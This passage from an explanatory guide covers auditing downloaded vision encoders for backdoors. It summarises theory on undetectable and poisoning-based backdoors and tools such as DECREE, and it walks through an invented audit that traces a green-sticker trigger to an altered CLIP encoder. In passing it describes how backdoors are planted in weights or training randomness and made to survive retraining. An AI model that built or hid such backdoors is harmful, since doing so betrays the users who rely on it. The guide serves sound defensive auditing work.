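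The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and all the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model: those that use Random Fourier Features and networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. In both cases, the attacker trains on the genuine data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove this for deep networks such as CLIP's encoders. Neither theorem implies that existing attacks such as BadEncoder are undetectable.

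*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison training data has less power. If the model learns which inputs are triggers solely from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

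Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor may have after finding poison in a training set but usually lacks at the start. The result also doesn't cover poisoned images that the attacker has optimised to suit a secret trigger, or a backdoor written directly into the weights, as in BadEncoder, so an auditor can't rely on it for a downloaded encoder.

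Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. A customer could require proof that the provider ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. Adding noise to each input can also disable a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input. Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a signature backdoor that survives it.

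### Why a working trigger is stronger evidence

DECREE's score measures the size of a pattern, and the auditor has to infer from it whether the encoder is backdoored. With a recovered trigger, the auditor can test this more directly by adding the trigger to new images and counting how many move to the target. If nearly all of them do, the auditor has observed the harmful behaviour in a test that others can repeat, so the base rate matters much less.

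The auditor must test the pattern on new images because it may work only on the images used in the search. The auditor also needs to compare the result with results from clean models, since they can respond to optimised patterns too. Reese and colleagues describe tests on TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers in which an optimised patch covering about 3.5% of the picture consistently fooled both clean and backdoored models. Smaller patches were less reliable, and the planted triggers generally worked better than patches found in clean models.

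Comparing a recovered trigger with a random patch isn't enough, because in the same tests, black patches and random noise in the background had no effect even on models that optimised patches could fool. A fairer control is to run the same search, with the same limit on trigger size, on several clean encoders with the same architecture.

Even a trigger that passes these checks doesn't show who was responsible, because an attack, an ownership mark or an accident like the birthday cake could have produced it. Finding the cause requires file histories, training records and evidence about who controlled them.

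### An invented audit

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A retailer uses an online service to sort product photographs into 20 categories. The supplier won't say which encoder the service uses. The auditor can submit photographs, and the service returns a label and a score for each category.

| Test | Possible with queries alone? | Result that would justify a request to the supplier |
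|---|---|---|
| Identify the encoder | Yes, from a list of candidates | One candidate matches far more often than the rest: ask for the encoder file's hash |
| Try known or suspected triggers | Yes | Unrelated photographs move to one category: ask for the weights and training images |
| Search for an unknown trigger | Possibly, but at great cost | A small pattern works on most new photographs: ask for the weights and training images |
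| Scan the encoder with DECREE | No, this needs the weights | – |
| Screen inputs with DeDe or BackdoorIDS | No, these need embeddings | – |
| Search the training data | No | – |

The auditor begins with the encoder test from Fu and colleagues, using ten candidates and 510 queries to the service. A public CLIP encoder matches on 21 of 50 pairs, and no other candidate matches on more than two. The z-score is 2.83, well above the 1.7 threshold. Fu and colleagues calculate a false positive rate of 4.45% for that threshold by assuming the scores of wrong candidates follow a bell curve. Here most of those scores are zero, so the auditor reports the match counts and doesn't quote the 4.45%.

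The public CLIP encoder passes a DECREE scan, but the service may use an altered copy. The auditor asks the supplier for the hash of the file the service uses, and the supplier refuses.

Searching the service for an unknown trigger would be expensive. At 200 queries per image per step, as in Fu and colleagues' method, a search with 32 images, 400 steps and 20 categories would need about 51 million queries, with no guarantee of success. The auditor instead adds 25 triggers from published attacks to 200 product photographs and writes:

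> **These tests found no backdoor.** The auditor added 25 known triggers to 200 photographs. No trigger moved more than four photographs to the same wrong category. The auditor did not search for unknown triggers or examine the service's weights or training data, so the service may still contain a backdoor.

A month later, the retailer finds 40 products that the service has wrongly labelled "gift card". In 31 of the photographs, the product has the same round green sticker. The sticker might be a trigger, or these products might have something else in common. The auditor updates the finding:

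> This result is **suspicious**. Of 40 products wrongly labelled "gift card", 31 have the same green sticker. The auditor has not yet tested whether the sticker causes the error. The supplier should preserve the current model and its training records.

A low DECREE score with no working trigger would also belong in this category. The report should then give the probability and the assumption behind it, for example: "If one in 100 comparable encoders is backdoored, the chance that this one is backdoored is about 36%. Sampling error alone gives a range of 14% to 82%."

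The auditor next copies the sticker onto 200 new photographs from the other 19 categories, all of which the service had labelled correctly. The service now labels 188 of them "gift card". A scrambled version of the sticker does this to only three. The auditor also builds a similar classifier on the public CLIP encoder, and there the real sticker changes five labels to "gift card". The finding becomes:

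> **The test demonstrated a backdoor.** Adding the green sticker changed the label to "gift card" for 188 of 200 new photographs (94%, 95% confidence interval 90% to 97%). A scrambled sticker did so for three. The auditor has not established whether anyone planted this behaviour, or whether it comes from the encoder or from the supplier's own training.

The last sentence is needed because the sticker may have been in all of the supplier's training photographs of gift cards. The behaviour would then be an accident, though a dishonest seller could still exploit it. The result is strong enough to justify asking for the weights and the training photographs.

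This time the supplier agrees. The encoder's hash differs from the official one, and the sticker doesn't appear in the supplier's own training photographs. The auditor substitutes the official CLIP encoder and changes nothing else. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stays the same, but the sticker now changes only four of 200 labels. The auditor can now report that the behaviour comes from the altered encoder. The supplier says it downloaded that file from an account that has since been deleted. To find out who altered it, the auditor would need the hub's upload records and the supplier's download logs.
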